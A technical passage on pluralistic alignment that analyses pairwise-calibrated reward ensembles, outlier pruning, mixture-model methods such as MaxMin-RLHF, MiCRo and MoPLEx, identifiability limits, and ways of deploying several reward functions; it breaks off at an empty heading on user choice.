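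A low average error guarantees little about the particular pairs a developer cares about. With eight functions and an average error of 0.031, the vote shares for as many as one pair in eight could be wrong by 50 percentage points. A sample of real people at least preserves every unanimous preference, but an ensemble trained on vote shares may not.

### Removing outliers

A well-calibrated ensemble may contain a reward function that few people would accept on its own. Halpern and colleagues measure how unrepresentative a reward function r is with a disagreement score Φ(r), the probability that r and a randomly chosen person disagree on a randomly chosen pair. For a single prompt whose pairs all count equally, Φ(r) is the average swap distance between r's ranking and people's rankings, divided by the number of pairs. Micha therefore describes an ensemble as having no outliers when none of its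 rankings has a much worse Kemeny score than the best possible ranking.

Let Φ_min be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve, and choose a number β of at least 2. For an ε-calibrated ensemble, r is an outlier if

Φ(r) > β · Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε.

Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). They also show how to obtain an ensemble with no outliers and a calibration error of at most

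(√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

The proof starts from the reward function closest to the ensemble's combined vote. Its distance from that vote equals its average disagreement with the ensemble's members. By Markov's inequality, members with at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight disagree with this function by at least β − 1 times that average, so the remaining members are less than β times as far from the combined vote as the closest function is. The terms with √ε account for the difference between the ensemble and the population.

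To prune the ensemble, the developer sorts its functions by how much they disagree with the combined vote, removes those that disagree most, up to a total weight of 1/(β − 1), and rescales the remaining weights. Pruning changes the ensemble's vote share for any pair by at most the weight removed.

Pruning can remove a minority instead of an extremist. Suppose 90% of people hold reward function A, and 10% hold B, which reverses A on every pair. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give perfect calibration. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.9. With β = 5 the threshold is 0.5, so pruning removes B as an outlier and gives A all the weight. The calibration error is then 0.01, within the theorem's limit of 0.0625, but the ensemble no longer represents the 10% who hold B. With k = 10, PSC, the guarantee for solid coalitions, would have required one output ranking to match B.

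The procedure also removes functions when there are no outliers. With β = 11, the threshold in this example is 1.1, which no score can exceed, but pruning may still remove up to 10% of the weight, so it removes B.

Pruning may leave harmful reward functions in the ensemble. Suppose a function follows the majority on ordinary prompts but prefers a dangerous answer on 1% of prompts. Because the score measures unpopularity averaged over all pairs, this function's score is barely above the minimum, and pruning would probably keep it. A developer who worries about harm should test each function directly on dangerous prompts.

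The theorem is also informative only where people mostly agree. If the majority has 75% of the votes on average, every reward function has a score between 0.25 and 0.75. So no function can be an outlier once β reaches 3, but at β = 3 the theorem guarantees only that outliers have at most half of the total weight.

### Learning from a limited number of votes

The true vote shares are unknown, and a developer sees only the votes of n annotators on each of N pairs. Halpern and colleagues show that the expected error measured on such data is the true calibration error plus a constant,

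C = E[p(1 − p)/n].

For a 60–40 split and four annotators, C is 0.06, so a perfect ensemble would appear to have an error of 0.06. This is about twice the worst-case error of the best ensemble with eight functions. Because C is the same for every ensemble, it doesn't affect which one is best. In principle, one vote per pair would be enough to find the best ensemble if the dataset had enough pairs and different people judged them. A developer with at least two votes per pair can also estimate C by averaging s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over the observed shares s, then subtract it from the apparent error.

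How much data training needs depends on the flexibility of the reward functions. Their VC-dimension d is the largest number of pairs on which they can produce every possible pattern of preferences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every ensemble of k functions is within

√(2d′ ln(eN/d′)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

of its true error plus C, where d′ = 20(d + 1)k · ln(2(d + 1)k). The number of pairs required therefore grows slightly faster than the product of k and d, which is another reason to keep the ensemble small.

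The bound does not explain why training succeeds on actual datasets. If each reward function is a final layer of 4,096 weights on a frozen network, d is at most 4,096. With k = 8, d′ is then about 7.3 million, and the bound falls below 1, the largest possible error, only at about 39 million pairs, while the largest dataset in the experiments has 263,256.

### Training one reward model after another

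Training all the reward models and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time, a method statisticians call forward stagewise additive modelling.

1. Train the first reward model to make σ(r₁(x, a) − r₁(x, b)) as close as possible to the vote share p, measured by squared error.
2. For every pair, calculate the residual p − p̂, the part of the vote share that the current ensemble misses.
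3. Train the next reward model in the same way, with the residual as the target instead of the vote share.
4. Add the new model and reset all the weights to minimise the error on the training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are k models or the error on separate validation data stops falling.

Training uses the sigmoid σ because gradient descent can't learn from a vote that jumps from 0 to 1. In the finished ensemble, each model's vote is either 0 or 1. Resetting the weights is easy because the reward functions stay fixed during that step. Total training time grows in proportion to k.

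Micha's example illustrates a weakness in the third step. Suppose the first function ranks (a,b,c). The residual for a over b is 2/3 − 1 = −1/3, so the second function should prefer b to a. If the second function also ranks c last, giving it a weight of 1/3 corrects the share.

However, the residuals give no incentive to do so. Everyone prefers a to c, and the first function ranks a above c, so the residual for that pair is zero. A target of zero pushes the second function to rank c above a if the data list a first, and a above c if they list c first. Listing the pair in both orders pushes the two scores towards a tie.

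Resetting the weights limits the damage, because a function that adds more error than it removes gets little weight. But the procedure does not ensure that each function resembles a view somebody holds. Halpern and colleagues present it as a heuristic, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight reward models on each of four public datasets, starting from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They needed several votes on the same pair, which ruled out datasets such as PRISM.

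| Dataset | Pairs | Votes per pair | Average majority | Source of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | Crowdworkers and experts |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | Existing reward models |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | Human ratings of helpfulness |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | Human comparisons of summaries |

Ten reward models supplied the votes in PersonalLLM, so its results are not evidence about human disagreement. The size of HelpSteer2 is puzzling because about 11,000 prompts with two responses each would give only about 11,000 pairs. Perhaps the count includes both orders of each pair.

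Halpern and colleagues compared the ensembles with the best possible deterministic reward, a single function that prefers the majority's response on every pair. Its error on a pair is the square of the minority's share, or 0.16 for a 60–40 split. On prompts held out from training, two to four reward models were enough to get below this error on all four datasets. Adding more models helped less, and the gains tapered off at about six.

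The comparison is generous to the single reward in one respect, because the floor assumes that it knows the majority on every test pair. Real reward models make mistakes. In another respect the floor is easy to beat, because the single reward must treat every majority as unanimous. An ensemble of any function and its reverse, with equal weights, gives 50% for every pair without knowing anything about people's preferences. Its error on a pair with majority share q is (q − 1/2)², compared with (1 − q)² for the floor. After averaging over pairs, the floor exceeds this error by

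3/4 − (average majority share).

On the averages in the table, always predicting 50% beats the floor by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, but falls short of it by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. Beating the floor on MultiPref therefore shows very little by itself. The Reddit TL;DR result is the most informative, because beating the floor there required the models to predict something about which summaries people prefer.

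The small number of votes also makes disagreement hard to interpret. If people chose at random, the majority would have on average 69% of the votes with four people and 75% with three. The figure for HelpSteer2 is close to what random choices would produce. The figure for MultiPref is even lower, which suggests that the selection of pairs or the treatment of ties affected it. Much of the disagreement that these two ensembles learned to reproduce could be chance.

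The size of the ensembles is also unclear. According to the paper's main text, the parameters copied from the fine-tuned model stay frozen, but according to its appendix, training updates all of them. If those parameters are frozen, the eight reward models could share one network and would need little extra storage, but otherwise they are eight complete networks.

### What a single model can match

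A Bradley–Terry reward model also outputs probabilities, so it is a more demanding baseline than a deterministic reward. For one pair, it can match any vote share short of unanimity. It can also match the shares for two pairs, a versus b and b versus c, but those two shares then determine its prediction for a versus c. If 60% of people prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, it predicts that 69% prefer a to c. In a real population with the same two shares, the share preferring a to c could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

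The table compares several models of the four-person profile, with one output ranking for each deterministic reward function.

| Model | 1 over 2 | 2 over 3 | 1 over 3 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True vote shares | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| One deterministic reward, (1,2,3) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.125 |
| One Bradley–Terry model | 58% | 58% | 67% | 0.027 |
| (1,2,3) with weight 2/3, (3,2,1) with weight 1/3 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.014 |
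| (1,2,3) with weight 1/2, (2,3,1) and (3,1,2) with weight 1/4 each | 75% | 75% | 50% | 0 |

The single Bradley–Terry model removes most of the error without any ensemble. Its advantage over the floor could be just as large on real data, so comparing the ensemble with this model's probabilities would be a better test than the one Halpern and colleagues report. This would take little extra work, since their first reward model already produces probabilities during training.

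A single model can avoid the Bradley–Terry restriction by taking both responses as input and predicting the vote share directly. *Judging with Confidence* trains judge models this way and proves that a sufficiently flexible model that maximises a reward based on squared error will output the true share for almost every input. Such a judge could in principle reach zero calibration error.

The strongest reason to use an ensemble is therefore that a developer can train a different policy on each of its reward functions. A judge that outputs 60% does not provide a separate objective for the other 40%. A policy trained on a single Bradley–Terry reward with a weak penalty will nearly always give the majority's answer, however accurate the reward model's probabilities are.

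### How different the reward functions are

This advantage disappears if all the functions choose similar answers. Halpern and colleagues tested for this by generating 100 varied responses to each of 50 prompts and ranking them with every reward function. They then compared each pair of functions using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two functions with a correlation of τ disagree on the order of a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of the response pairs.

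| Dataset | Lowest τ | Highest τ |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | −0.33 | 0.69 |
| PersonalLLM (seven functions) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 0.22 | 0.50 |

The functions in the MultiPref ensemble are not copies of one another, since even the most similar pair disagrees on about 15% of response pairs. But low correlation alone doesn't show that they represent different human views, because functions with random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The second function has a correlation of −0.07 with the first. This could reflect real disagreement, or the second function could have lost preferences that nearly everyone shares, which the residual targets allow.

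The functions in a perfectly calibrated ensemble should disagree with each other as often as people do. For a pair with vote share p, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two functions drawn at random according to their weights should disagree with the same probability. The diversity test could not check this because it used newly generated responses without human votes.

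The chosen answers make the differences look smaller. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five functions all chose cautious answers that varied mainly in length and emphasis. On a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth chose the same answer. Halpern and colleagues selected these prompts as illustrations, so the examples don't measure how diverse the answers typically are.

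### What vote shares leave out

A perfectly calibrated ensemble can still leave out a response that many people rank first. Suppose all six orders of responses a, b and c are equally common. Every pairwise vote share is 50%, so an ensemble of the two rankings (a,b,c) and (c,b,a), weighted equally, has a calibration error of zero. A third of people rank b first, but b is first in neither ranking. If each ranking is used to train a policy that always gives the top response, users will see a and c equally often and never see b.

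Three equally weighted rankings, (a,b,c), (b,c,a) and (c,a,b), would give each response its correct share of first places. But their calibration error is worse, at 0.028, because two of the three rankings put a above b, two put b above c and two put c above a, so every pairwise share is off by a sixth. A developer who minimised the calibration error would choose the pair that never puts b first.

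More pairwise votes can't solve this. When every share is 50%, the proportion of people who put b first could be anything from zero to one half. For example, if half the people rank the options (b,a,c) and the other half rank them (c,a,b), every pair is evenly split. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine preferences over larger sets, and suggest asking people for rankings or for the best of several responses. Community Alignment contains choices among four responses, so a developer could add the share of first choices to the training objective.

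Vote shares also do not show why people disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous choices between two responses cannot separate lasting differences between people from answers that a forced choice hides, such as "no preference". If everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, each response gets 50% of the votes, and a calibrated ensemble contains two opposing factions that do not exist. Asking people again and letting them abstain provide complementary information about why they disagree.

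*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without knowing which annotator gave which answer, no estimator in a broad class that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably measure how much reward gaps vary between users, even with unlimited data. Recovering the groups behind the votes is therefore a different task from matching the vote shares.

Knowing who gave each vote does not always improve an ensemble. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) compares ensembles with one member per annotator to ensembles trained on random draws from everyone's labels. The tasks are text classification, such as detecting abusive language, rather than choosing between responses. One member per annotator worked best on two datasets where each person had labelled enough examples to show a stable viewpoint. Random draws worked better on a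 dataset with 670 annotators and uneven coverage, and on one with only three annotators. Most preference datasets resemble the one with 670 annotators, with many people and few judgments from each.

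## Finding hidden groups of annotators with mixture models

A mixture model assumes that each annotator belongs to one of k hidden groups, each with its own reward function. To match vote shares, the reward functions only need to reproduce the data in combination. A mixture model is also meant to identify which preferences the same people hold. If this works, the developer gets k reward functions and the share of the population each one represents. With short rankings, however, quite different groups can produce exactly the same data.

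### Expectation–maximisation

Write Dᵢ for the judgments of annotator i and α_c for the share of people in group c. P_c(Dᵢ) is the probability of those judgments under group c's reward function. For pairwise choices it is a product of Bradley–Terry probabilities, and for rankings it is a product of Plackett–Luce probabilities. Training looks for the shares and reward functions that maximise the log-likelihood

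Σᵢ log( Σ_c α_c · P_c(Dᵢ) ).

The inner sum averages over the groups because we don't know which group the annotator is in. The standard method for this kind of problem is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and refitting the reward functions.

1. Start with k different reward functions and equal shares.
2. For each annotator i and group c, compute the probability of membership, γ_ic = α_c · P_c(Dᵢ) / Σ_l α_l · P_l(Dᵢ).
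3. Set each share α_c to the average of γ_ic over all annotators.
4. Refit each group's reward function to everyone's judgments, giving those of annotator i the weight γ_ic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood stops rising.

The reward functions must differ at the start, because identical ones would give identical probabilities and the groups would never separate.

Suppose there are two groups with current shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and one annotator has made three choices.

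| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current share | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the first choice | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the second choice | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the third choice | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.2016 | 0.0240 |
| Probability of membership | 89% | 11% |

In step 4, this annotator's choices get a weight of 0.89 in group 1's fit and 0.11 in group 2's. The first choice alone would have given weights of 0.80 and 0.20, so several choices from one person make the assignment more certain. If the dataset does not record who made each choice, the method has to assign each one separately, on much weaker evidence.

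EM resembles the clustering heuristic for central rankings, but uses likelihood instead of swap distance. Like that heuristic, it can stop at a solution far from the best one.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early version of this approach for language models. They begin with a result against using a single reward. For reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, they prove that the weights fitted to the pooled data differ from group u's own weights by at least

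ε(1 − η_u) / (4D),

where η_u is the group's share of the data and D limits the size of the features. The number ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the same for both, so in an 80–20 population the bound is four times as large for the minority. A second theorem extends this to the trained policy, which earns less of the group's reward than a policy trained for that group alone.

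Their remedy has two parts. EM first learns one reward function per group. It assigns each user entirely to the group that makes all of that user's choices most probable, so the annotator in the example would count fully towards group 1. The method then trains a single policy π to maximise

min_c E[r_c(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy towards that group's reward function. Chakraborty and colleagues take this objective from the egalitarian principle in social choice that a society should be judged by the welfare of its worst-off members.

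The objective doesn't depend on group sizes. Suppose 90% of people get a reward of 1 from response a and 0 from b, and the other 10% get the reverse. Without the penalty, the best policy gives each response half the time, as it would for a 50–50 split. If a third response gives everyone 0.6, the best policy always gives that response. This protects small groups more than proportionality does, and it favors compromises that proportional output rankings might never put first.

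The objective also compares reward levels between groups, which people's choices do not reveal. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores does not change its predicted choices, but that group would then almost never count as the worst off. A developer has to put the functions on a common scale first, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to what it gets from the reference model.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method with GPT-2 on film reviews. In their simulation, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and the other 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min policy produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one review could satisfy both groups.

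The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as one group became more common.

| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

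When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a coin toss. With 30 training users in each of two groups, expectation-maximization (EM) placed every user in the correct group after four rounds.

Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 as the judge. On three pairs of groups, the max–min policy won 56–60% of comparisons by the minority's standards, compared with 45–46% for a single reward trained on 10-to-1 data. But the EM experiment used evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward trained on an even split, which won 52–54%. The test had only 50 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that a single reward can fail a small group, but weaker evidence that max–min training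 does better than a single reward trained on evenly split data.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

MaxMin-RLHF uses the same k groups for every prompt. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the groups' weights vary:

P(a ≻ b | x) = Σ_c w_c(x) · σ(r_c(x, a) − r_c(x, b)).

A small network, the router, takes the prompt x and outputs the weights w_c(x). Each reward function is only a final layer on a shared frozen model of 3 billion parameters, so adding another reward function adds very few parameters. The method needs no annotator identities because it treats every comparison separately.

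A second stage adapts the router to information about the user's intent, such as a request for scientific rigor. It needs about 50 labelled examples for each criterion. For each example, the method multiplies the current weight of each reward function c by p_c^(1/τ), where p_c is the probability c assigns to the recorded choice, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The router learns to predict the new weights from the prompt and the added information. With τ = 1, the weight update is the same calculation as step 2 of EM.

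The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response. In these datasets, the "groups" are rating criteria such as correctness or humor, not groups of people. HelpSteer2 and RPR are small datasets with ratings on several criteria, and preference-700K is a large collection of ordinary comparisons.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture, fixed weights | Mixture, adapted weights |
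|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

Adapted weights were 2 to 4 points better than fixed ones. Some of this advantage must come from the router having information about which criterion applied, which the fixed mixture lacked. With fixed weights, the mixture clearly beat a single reward only when both were trained on RPR, where the single reward did unusually badly.

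*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that use EM to infer hidden types of annotator and train a policy for each type directly, without a separate reward model. According to the paper, Chidambaram and colleagues argue that pairwise choices alone may not be enough to separate the types, and that developers should collect richer feedback, such as preferences among three responses.

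### When different groups produce the same data

A statistical model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of data. Mixture models often aren't identifiable. For example, suppose annotators compare one pair of responses. If half of them choose the first response 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, it gets 60% of the votes. It also gets 60% if every annotator chooses it 60% of the time.

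*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with longer rankings. In one population, half the people rank four responses ABCD and the other half BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half BACD. The table shows the rankings each population would produce if every annotator saw only three of the responses.

| Responses shown | Population 1 (ABCD, BADC) | Population 2 (ABDC, BACD) |
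|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | ABC, BAC | ABC, BAC |
| A, B, D | ABD, BAD | ABD, BAD |
| A, C, D | ACD, ADC | ADC, ACD |
| B, C, D | BCD, BDC | BDC, BCD |

Each row contains the same two rankings for both populations, each held by half the people. Rankings of three responses therefore cannot distinguish the populations, however many are collected. Pairwise comparisons cannot either, because every ranking of three already includes its pairs. Rankings of all four responses would distinguish them. So would having each annotator compare A with B and C with D, if the dataset recorded who made each comparison, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D in the first population but D to C in the second.

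Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove a general limit. A mixture of k Plackett–Luce models over m responses is not identifiable if

m ≤ 2k − 1.

Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, five groups at least ten, and eight groups at least sixteen. Zhao and colleagues prove that four responses are enough for two groups, and they conjecture that the limit is also exact for more than two groups.

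The proof uses groups that give every response except one the same score. The probability of a ranking then depends only on the position of that one response, so m numbers describe each group completely. If 2k is larger than m, the lists of numbers for any 2k such groups must be linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of positive and negative multiples of them adds up to zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures with the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues choose the scores so that each side contains exactly k groups.

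This shows only that some mixtures are ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues prove that when m is at least 6, ambiguous cases are vanishingly rare as long as k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where the exclamation mark means factorial. For eight responses, this allows up to six groups, while the strict limit allows at most four. Identifying a mixture close to an ambiguous one could still require an enormous amount of data.

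Neither result applies to typical preference data. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that divided Irish voters into four blocs based on their rankings of five candidates. For four groups, the strict limit requires at least eight candidates and the less strict result requires at least six, so quite different blocs might fit the votes equally well.

Showing each person a few responses from a larger set does not help either. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that if people rank at most l of the m responses, k groups are not identifiable when l ≤ 2k − 1, however large m is. It also covers data with only first choices, which cannot identify even two groups. Annotators in Community Alignment choose the best of four responses, so a developer would have to link each annotator's choices across prompts to identify groups.

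### Lengthening the rankings with generated responses

MoPLEx, the method of Li and colleagues, tries to get around this limit without asking people for more rankings.

1. The base language model writes extra responses to each prompt, and the method places them below all the annotated ones, in no particular order.
2. EM fits k Plackett–Luce models to the lengthened rankings. Each group's reward function comes from its own set of small additions to the base model's weights.
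3. To save computation, the method scores only a few responses exactly and estimates the rest.

The extra responses enter the denominators of the Plackett–Luce formula. If an annotator prefers a to b, and a group's reward function scores them 1 and 0, the probability of this choice is normally 73%. With two added responses that also score 0, the ranking's probability is e/(e + 3) × 1/3, or about 16%. Training can now raise the likelihood by lowering the scores of the added responses, as well as by widening the gap between a and b.

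The estimates in the third step use the gradient, which describes how a score changes with small changes in the input. For an exactly scored response y₀ and another response y, the formula is

r(y) ≈ r(y₀) + ∇r(y₀) · (h(y) − h(y₀)),

where h converts the text into the numbers that the network takes as input. The method averages this estimate over all the exactly scored responses. Li and colleagues report errors below 5% on their main dataset, but this is the average squared relative error. For the most distant responses they tested, it corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the score.

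Training with exact scores for every response ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card when rankings had more than 20 responses. The approximation handled 32 responses per ranking with only six exact scores. It predicted preferences better than the best exact version, using 1.6 times less computing time and 1.9 times less memory. Generating the extra responses took about an hour, compared with seven hours of training. Twelve groups added 40.5% to the base model's parameters, far less than twelve complete models would add.

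Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets with known groups. In UltraFeedback, the four groups are criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, each with its own ranking of four responses. In Persona, the groups are twelve simulated people of different ages, sexes and races, who compare two responses at a time.

| | UltraFeedback, 4 groups | Persona, 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| **Rankings assigned to the correct group** | | |
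| Random guessing | 25% | 8% |
| Best earlier mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| **Pairs of responses ordered correctly** | | |
| Best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Best earlier mixture | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The earlier mixtures include MaxMin-RLHF and MiCRo. The gains are large, but they probably do not come from solving the identifiability problem. The extra responses always go at the bottom, whoever made the ranking, so two populations that produce the same rankings of the original responses also produce the same lengthened rankings. Li and colleagues prove that lengthened rankings make the groups identifiable, but their proof uses the probabilities of rankings with a generated response at the top, and such rankings never appear in the method's data.

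The paper's ablation supports this doubt. Without the generated responses, MoPLEx still ordered 70.7% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, so most of its lead over earlier mixture models comes from something else.

The method's 57.1% accuracy on Persona could also come partly from differences in the texts each persona judged, rather than in their preferences. Two responses can be ranked in only two ways, so the method can assign rankings of any given pair to at most two different groups. If all twelve simulated people had judged the same pairs, it could assign at most 2 in 12 correctly, or about 17%. A higher accuracy is possible only if different personas judged different prompts or responses.

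The accuracy on pairs may also be too high. Li and colleagues infer the group of each test ranking and then use that group's model to predict the ranking. If they infer the group from the test ranking itself, as the membership formula does, the prediction depends on the answer it is being tested against.

Placing every generated response last is also a strong assumption. Li and colleagues checked it on UltraFeedback and found that 81% of the generated responses scored below the annotated ones and none reached the top two places. But the scores came from trained ranking models, so they are weak evidence of what people would think. If each generated response had an 81% chance of belonging below the annotated ones, and errors were independent, placing four of them last would be right for all four only 43% of the time. The best settings for Persona added 24 responses to each pair, which would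 make that chance much lower.

Errors would do the most harm if they affected groups unequally. Some people may like the base model's plain style, and MoPLEx would train their group's reward function against that preference. The problem could also grow with base models better than the one tested, which had only 0.6 billion parameters. Asking annotators to rank a few generated responses would test the assumption and provide real information about the groups.

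### Real groups or any set that fits

A developer may not need to identify the real groups of annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same vote shares, so their calibrated ensembles aim only to match the shares.

Confusing populations 1 and 2 matters little if the system uses only top responses, but it matters more if users choose among whole rankings. The same applies to the earlier output rankings that recombined two groups' preferences.

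The max–min objective depends heavily on finding the real groups, because the same overall vote share can lead to very different policies. With the 60% vote share for a, suppose we measure each group's reward relative to an even mix of a and b. If everyone chooses a 60% of the time, the best policy without a penalty always gives a. If two equal groups choose it 90% and 30% of the time, any move away from the even mix makes one group worse off, so the best policy gives each response half the time.

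Even the average reward is ambiguous. The score of a exceeds that of b by 0.41 for everyone in the population without groups, but by an average of 0.67 in the population with two groups, where the gaps are 2.20 and −0.85. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows more generally that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the expected reward across users.

Developers should not necessarily represent every group, even if the group is real. Shen and colleagues warn that a learned reward function may reflect harmful or malicious preferences. They suggest testing each function on safety datasets and switching off any that gives unusually high scores to rejected responses.

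### Choosing the number of groups

EM does not determine k. Adding a group can never lower the best achievable likelihood on the training data, because the new group could have a share of zero. Developers therefore usually try several values and compare how well each predicts new data. On Persona, MoPLEx ordered 65.2% of pairs correctly with 4 groups, 69.6% with 8, 76.4% with 12 and 76.7% with 16. Accuracy leveled off at the true number of groups, but real annotators may not fall into a definite number of groups.

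Good predictions do not show that the groups are real, since mixtures with different groups can produce the same distribution of rankings and therefore predict equally well. A developer can also fit the model several times, from different starting points and on different halves of the annotators. If the groups change a lot between runs, they probably don't describe the population reliably.

The k that predicts best may also differ from the number of representatives a developer wants. The developer must then round each group's share to a whole number of votes, as with clusters of rankings.

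### Groups too small for a component

A mixture with too few components merges some groups, which recreates the original problem with a single reward inside one component. Suppose 90 people who prefer a and 10 who prefer b end up in the same component. Its reward function then predicts a 90% chance of choosing a, and the ten people's preference looks like random error. The max–min objective cannot protect these ten people either, because it covers only the groups that EM has found.

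Whether a group gets a component depends on how much that component would improve the likelihood, so a small group needs very distinctive preferences or many recorded judgments. Mixture models have no equivalent of PSC, which guarantees an output ranking to any n/k people with the same set of favorites. But they don't require exact agreement, so a group can still get a component if its members make a few unusual choices.

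The estimated shares can also be misleading. Shen and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality to stop one reward function from dominating. With two groups, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the loss per comparison by 0.18 relative to equal weights. Correctly predicting a 60–40 split instead of guessing 50–50 lowers the loss by only 0.02. The penalty could therefore easily outweigh the evidence about group sizes, and a developer who needs weights proportional to group sizes should estimate them again without the penalty.

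### People who fit more than one group

Halpern and colleagues object that sorting people into groups assumes each person's outlook is stable across contexts. Someone may want blunt answers about computer code and tactful ones about a bereavement. Assigning each person as a whole to a group handles such cases badly, because it treats all their choices as evidence about one fixed membership.

Suppose there are two equally large groups, and each group's reward function assigns 80% probability to choices typical of its own group and 20% to choices typical of the other. An annotator makes 20 choices, 11 typical of group 1 and 9 typical of group 2. These choices are (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times as likely under group 1's reward function as under group 2's, so EM gives a 94% probability that the annotator belongs to group 1, even though their choices are almost evenly divided.

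Prompt-dependent weights avoid this by letting a different group's reward function dominate on each topic. But MiCRo assigns each comparison separately, so it ignores which choices came from the same person, and that is the best information for telling apart populations such as 1 and 2. A compromise is to record who made each comparison and give each person their own weights on the k reward functions, much as PAL does with its prototypes. The weights could also vary by topic, but then each person would have to judge enough prompts on every topic.

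## Using the reward functions: juries, menus, choice and sampling

Suppose a developer has trained five equally weighted reward functions. For some prompt, three of them score response a highest and two score response b highest, which matches a population that splits 60–40. The system still has to answer each user, and it can use the five functions to do so in four ways.

1. In a jury, one policy generates several responses, every reward function ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
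2. For a menu, the developer trains a policy on each reward function. All five policies answer the prompt, and the user sees every answer or a synthesis of them.
3. With user choice, the user selects one of the five policies, and only that policy answers.
4. With sampling, the system draws a policy at random according to its weight and returns its answer.

A jury that decides by majority always returns response *a*, while a menu shows both responses. A user who chooses a policy gets the response that policy ranks higher, and sampling returns *a* about 60% of the time.

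In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern and colleagues propose menus, user choice and sampling, and connect them to the three kinds of pluralism defined by Sorensen and colleagues. A menu or synthesis serves Overton pluralism, user choice serves steerable pluralism, and sampling serves distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues discuss juries separately, as a way to score a model by combining the judgments of many simulated people.

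### Menus and syntheses

An Overton-pluralistic model should present every reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Five policies can only approximate this set. A view that 10% of people hold may have no reward function of its own, and one of the five policies may favor an unreasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers and setting a minimum level of support. A developer could check the menu against the resulting list.

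A menu also does not show the policies' weights. If 90% of people favor one answer and 10% favor another, listing the answers side by side makes them look equally popular. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this kind of false balance and suggest showing the support for each answer. A menu could use the policies' weights as measures of support, but only if they match the share of people who rank each answer first, and pairwise calibration does not ensure that.

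A synthesis needs another model to combine the answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, that uses a base model, several models for particular communities and a separate model that summarises their output. The paper's own method instead trains one small model to write several perspectives. This takes less compute to run, but a developer can't trace each perspective back to a reward function and the people it represents.

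### Letting the user choose

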